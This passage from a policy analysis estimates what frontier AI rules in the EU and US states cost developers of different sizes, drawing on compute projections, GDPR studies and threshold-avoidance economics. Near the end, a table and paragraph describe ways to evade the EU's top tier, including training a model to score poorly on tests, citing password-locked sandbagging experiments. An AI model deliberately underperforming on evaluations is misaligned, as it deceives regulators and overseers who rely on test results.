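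| Yearly spending | Largest training run | Cost of that run | Duties that bind | Bill | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.6 million | None of those priced | $0 | 0% |
| $20 million | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $15 million | EU | $1.5 million | 7.5% |
| $400 million | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $167 million | EU and the short state list | $1.52 million | 0.38% |
| $20 billion | 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | All | $3 million | 0.015% |

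A typical small laboratory pays nothing under these rules. It must still meet the EU's basic documentation and copyright duties, which begin at 10^23 FLOP, according to CSIS.

The 7.5% cost is a real burden, and it comes entirely from the EU. It gets that high only if a company puts three-quarters of its budget into a single training run. Such a company could avoid the cost by using about 10% less compute, and it has a strong reason to do so. The burden is much smaller for a company with more money per model. At $60 million a year, the same $1.5 million is 2.5%.

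While the middle laboratory's revenue is below $500 million, the state laws add about $20,000 to the $1.5 million it spends on complying with the EU's rules. Once its revenue passes $500 million, the fees, the audit and the longer list of documents all apply, which adds $1.48 million, or 0.37% of its spending. Even if every state item cost five times as much as assumed here, the EU and state costs together would be $9 million, about 2% of its spending.

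### How many developers the rules may cover later

The present thresholds will cover more companies if training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch projected the largest training run in each year from spending, chip prices and the length of runs, with compute growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. It then assumed that the other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as they had been in the past, and counted those above 10^26 FLOP.

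| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after current building projects | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

The projection seems too high so far. Its median path put about ten models above the threshold by the start of 2026, but CSIS found three on Epoch's tracker that May. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, but judging by Anthropic's figures, some of it seems real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons why very large runs were slow to appear, both of which may be temporary. Companies were short of chips, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

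The 33 models on Epoch's 2025 list came from only 12 companies. At that ratio, 30 models would mean about 11 companies and 235 would mean about 85, though the ratio could easily change as training gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, after four years a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $35 million and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $3.5 million. A company with $100 million could then afford the larger run, which would make it subject to the states' short list of duties. The EU's fixed threshold would reach small companies first, and with the full set of duties, but the Commission can raise it. Epoch AI concludes that any regulator using such a threshold must either raise it over time or cope with a large number of models.

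California plans for this through a yearly review, which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as a response to the danger of "scope creep". The Department of Technology must consider the thresholds in federal and international rules and consult academics, industry and the open-source community, according to Goodwin (2025). It must also consider how easily a company can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Present evidence suggests that outsiders would struggle to verify whether a company meets the compute threshold, because public estimates of Claude's compute were far off.

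Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had since June proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company trains its models more efficiently.

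David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 he wrote that the draft, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argued the threshold is about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so smaller firms would bear costs meant for frontier developers. Most of the 2026 Claude models were much closer to the proposed threshold; they were less than ten times above it and may have been below it.

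Whether Sacks is right about small firms depends mostly on the revenue test. If a federal law used 10^25 FLOP and kept the $500 million revenue test for its heavier duties, those duties would newly apply to companies like Meta and Nvidia. Without a revenue test, they would also apply to independent companies such as Mistral, and in time to any start-up able to spend a few million dollars on a training run.

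## How compliance costs fall on small and large firms under other laws

The same cost takes a larger share of a small company's money than a large one's, as the $3 million bill did for the smallest of the three laboratories above. But laws exempt some firms, and firms adapt by hiring specialists, buying advice or changing what they sell. Economists have measured the results for older rules that covered thousands or millions of businesses.

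### Compliance work in American firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of their payroll American firms spend on following government rules of every kind. They used a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, which records what each workplace pays to each occupation. They also took 19,636 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do, and judged how far each task concerned regulation. A firm's compliance share is then:

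R = (w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …) ÷ W

Here w₁ is the firm's total pay to workers in the first occupation, r₁ is the share of that occupation's work that concerns regulation, and W is the firm's total wages. Suppose a firm with $10 million in wages pays $150,000 to compliance officers, who do nothing else, and $500,000 to personnel managers, who spend a tenth of their time on regulation. Its compliance share is $200,000 divided by $10 million, or 2%.

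Firms spent an average of 1.34% of their wages on regulatory work by the narrowest definition and 3.33% by the broadest, which includes tax. The share rose with size until a firm had about 500 employees, then fell. At firms of about that size, it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest, so the largest firms' share was about 25% higher than the smallest firms'. A purely fixed cost would instead take a smaller share of wages at larger firms.

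Trebbi and colleagues found the same hump when they compared firms within the same industry and state, and when they followed single firms as they grew, though it was weaker in manufacturing and utilities. They attribute the rise mainly to exemptions for small firms, and the fall to large firms' ability to afford specialists who do the work more efficiently. Specialists' share of compliance spending was nearly three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. Lighter enforcement against small firms didn't seem to explain the pattern.

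For a question about start-ups, the main weakness of the wage data is that they omit some costs and some firms. They exclude fees to outside lawyers and accountants, which a company without its own legal staff is more likely to pay. Industry surveys put those fees at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but these are averages for whole sectors. The data also don't separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules, and they don't include companies that regulation kept from opening. An older study cited by Trebbi and colleagues, Hopkins (1995), found that paperwork and tax compliance cost the smallest firms about twice as much, relative to turnover, as the largest.

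The state AI laws could produce a similar peak in costs relative to company size, because they also spare small companies most duties. Companies that have just passed $500 million in revenue would bear the largest relative cost, rather than ten-person start-ups. In the EU, the full cost can fall on a much smaller company.

The 47% and 18% figures don't transfer to AI developers, which spend unusually large sums on computing. Suppose the earlier laboratory, which spends $400 million a year, pays a quarter of that in wages. Its $1.52 million bill for frontier AI rules is 0.38% of its spending but about 1.5% of its wages. That share of wages is slightly more than the average American firm spent on compliance with all regulation, on the narrowest definition. A bill that is a tiny share of the laboratory's spending can therefore still mean a heavy workload for its small legal team.

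Firms that operated in several states had higher compliance shares than firms of the same size in a single state, and they seemed to concentrate the work in a few offices. The higher shares support the argument that a patchwork of state laws costs more to comply with than a single set of rules. But the result covers all state regulation, most of which is far less uniform than the three frontier AI laws.

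### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how organisations collect and use the personal data of people in the EU. Critics of AI regulation often cite it as a law that hurt small companies and helped Google and Facebook.

#### Apps

The most dramatic figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter it took effect. About a third of all apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

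The departing apps together had only about 3.3% of the market, so users lost little when they left. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that developers never launched. Total use of each new group of apps fell by 45.3%, almost as much as the number of launches, which suggests that the law prevented successful apps as well as weak ones. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, the law would have deterred only the weak ones.

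The study has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. Among apps from EU developers, 42.1% left the market in the following year, but the share ranged from 37.7% to 50% across six distant countries, including India and Japan. Either the GDPR affected developers worldwide about equally, or something else caused the exits.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google was itself removing apps from its store around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then began its first large removal of outdated ones. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Quarterly data can't separate the April losses from those in late May and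 June, when the law was in force. The number of apps in Apple's store fell by only about a tenth.

Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and thought their timing didn't fit. They also found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so this pattern fits both explanations.

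The fall in new apps is better evidence against the law, because launches also dropped by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out can't have been the cause. In the study's survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven reported having removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. It is therefore fairly plausible that the GDPR discouraged new apps, but doubtful that it eliminated a third of all apps.

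Even the second claim is weak evidence about compliance costs alone, because the GDPR both made apps more expensive to run and restricted the data that many of them used to sell advertising. In the survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. The frontier AI laws mostly require documents and tests, and they don't restrict a developer's main source of income unless they delay a release. The study also counts apps rather than companies, and a small app can belong to a large company.

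#### Websites and their suppliers

A law can also favour large firms by changing what their customers do. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

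Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the average website had cut its number of suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, a drop of 15%. Sites were more likely to keep big suppliers, so market concentration (the extent to which a few companies dominate a market) rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year, but sites still used 6% fewer advertising suppliers than before, and the market for those suppliers was 6.3% more concentrated.

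Johnson and colleagues had no valid control group and only one scan from before the law. They trust the one-week result most because sites had been adding suppliers for years, and that trend probably hid part of the law's later effect. Weak enforcement may also explain the rebound, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

The study suggests that small AI developers could lose customers, a cost that counting staff hours would miss. A business might choose a larger company's model because it expects fewer legal problems. But it has less reason to switch than a website does, because a website could be fined for its suppliers' use of personal data, whereas the frontier duties fall on the developer. A small laboratory's customer doesn't break SB 53 if the laboratory publishes a poor transparency report.

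#### Investment and innovation

Martin and von Grafenstein's *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the research, raises the same doubts about the app study as the Oxford researchers, but concludes that the law has harmed innovation in Europe. It also reports that many papers found larger effects on young and small companies.

Venture capital is the most relevant example for AI start-ups, which depend on outside money. According to studies in the review, the number of venture deals in the EU fell by about 22% to 25% after May 2018 compared with earlier trends and with the United States, and young companies lost the most. But part of the gap between the two regions may have nothing to do with privacy law, because American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated. Martin and von Grafenstein raise this problem about a study of cloud computing, and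 it applies here too.

Other effects were small. In German survey data up to 2020, firms' total output of innovations didn't fall, but sales from entirely new products dropped by 0.9% and sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms accounted for much of this shift.

Martin and von Grafenstein think uncertainty did more damage than the price of each compliance task. The GDPR sets broad principles and leaves firms to work out what they mean, under the threat of very large fines. Six years after it took effect, nearly 80% of German companies in one survey had still not fully implemented it. The EU's rules for AI models resemble the GDPR more than California's do. A small developer can check SB 53's seven reporting items in an afternoon, but it may need expensive advice to decide whether its safety framework is "state-of-the-art" under the EU's Code of Practice.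 This is a reason to expect the Code to burden small signatories more than its list of documents suggests.

### Staying below a threshold

Exempting small firms from a rule gives them a reason to stay small. Suppose a rule costs €20,000 a year and applies to firms with 50 or more employees, and each extra worker adds €5,000 a year in profit. A firm with 49 employees would lose money by hiring one more, and would come out ahead only if it hired at least five, bringing it to 54. We would therefore expect unusually many firms with 49 employees and unusually few with slightly more.

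Trebbi and colleagues describe this effect as well documented, especially in Europe, where research finds too many firms below the most efficient size and too few medium-sized firms. They cite, among others, a 2016 study of French firms by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen. The cost of such a threshold includes the hiring and investment that firms give up to avoid it, which compliance budgets leave out.

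The same reasoning applies to a training run. A developer gains by crossing a compute threshold if:

g × X > K

Here X is the developer's spending on computing above the threshold, g is its profit per dollar of that spending, and K is the cost of the duties. The table is based on the earlier estimates of compliance costs, an assumed profit of 20 cents per dollar, and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

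| Threshold | Cost of the duties | Extra computing needed to justify crossing | Runs that a developer might shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | Up to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| States, 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $500 million or less | $20,000 | $100,000 | Almost none |
| States, 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $500 million | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | Up to about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP |

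A developer planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut that computation by four-fifths to stay out of the EU's top tier. This would save it $1.5 million on compliance but produce a much weaker model. The cut makes sense only for a developer whose model would barely cross the threshold, and only while the developer expects to keep all its later models below it too.

The result depends on K. If a developer also feared a large fine or leaks of its confidential Model Report, and valued those risks at $20 million a year, it might shrink any training run that would otherwise use up to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Legal risk might therefore hold back a serious competitor, though paperwork alone is unlikely to.

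The revenue threshold is easier to manage. Because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, a developer heading for $502 million could delay $3 million of sales from December to January and avoid the heavier duties for a year, saving about $1.5 million. A fast-growing company could do this only once, because its sales the next year would be far above the threshold.

Nobody can yet test these predictions the way economists have tested employment rules, because detecting a pile-up below a threshold requires many firms and exact measurements. Public lists contain only a few dozen very large models, and estimates of their training compute are often wrong by a factor of two.

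### Ways out of the EU's top tier

A developer can also avoid duties without making its model less capable. *Red Teaming AI Policy* lists ways to do this under the EU's AI Act and calls them "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It gives the example of Chrysler, which designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, a category with less demanding environmental rules than passenger cars.

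The table sets out the methods most relevant to frontier developers, with the main obstacle to each.

| Method | How it could reduce duties | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model more efficiently | Keeps compute below 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can still designate a capable model |
| Train a small model on a larger one's outputs | Keeps the small model's own training run below the threshold | The Act counts compute spent on generating training data |
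| Spread training over many separate machines | Makes the total compute hard to measure | A developer that pays for the computing will usually know roughly how much it used |
| Publish only unflattering test results, or train the model to do badly on tests | Makes designation less likely | Doesn't help above the compute threshold |
| Describe the model as research | Uses the exemption for scientific research | Ends if the developer sells the model |
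| Publish the weights | Uses the exemption for open-source models | Doesn't cover models with systemic risk |

It is technically possible to make a model score poorly on a test on purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models so that a password controlled how well they did on a test. The paper compares this to the software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests. Volkswagen's case also shows the danger for a company that gets caught.

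The paper found little documented avoidance of the AI Act by June 2025. That is weak evidence that developers will comply, because the duties for general-purpose models hadn't yet taken effect. The paper supports most of its predictions with cases from other industries.

Avoidance will also be hard to recognise, because the first method in the table is ordinary good engineering. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, as a company avoiding the state laws would. Efficiency is the more likely reason, given Anthropic's support for a lower threshold.

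A small developer may prefer leaving the European market to any of these methods. Suppose a laboratory has $20 million in annual revenue, 5% of it from the EU. Complying with the EU's rules would cost it $1.5 million a year, more than its $1 million in European sales, so it would do better to block European users. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue and the same European share would have $20 million in European sales and would probably stay.

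Similarly, Johnson and colleagues found that under the GDPR, websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more suppliers than sites with a large share or none. They suggest this is because fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so a site with few EU visitors risked a fine that was large relative to its EU business. The AI Act's maximum fine likewise isn't lower for a company that does little of its business in the EU.
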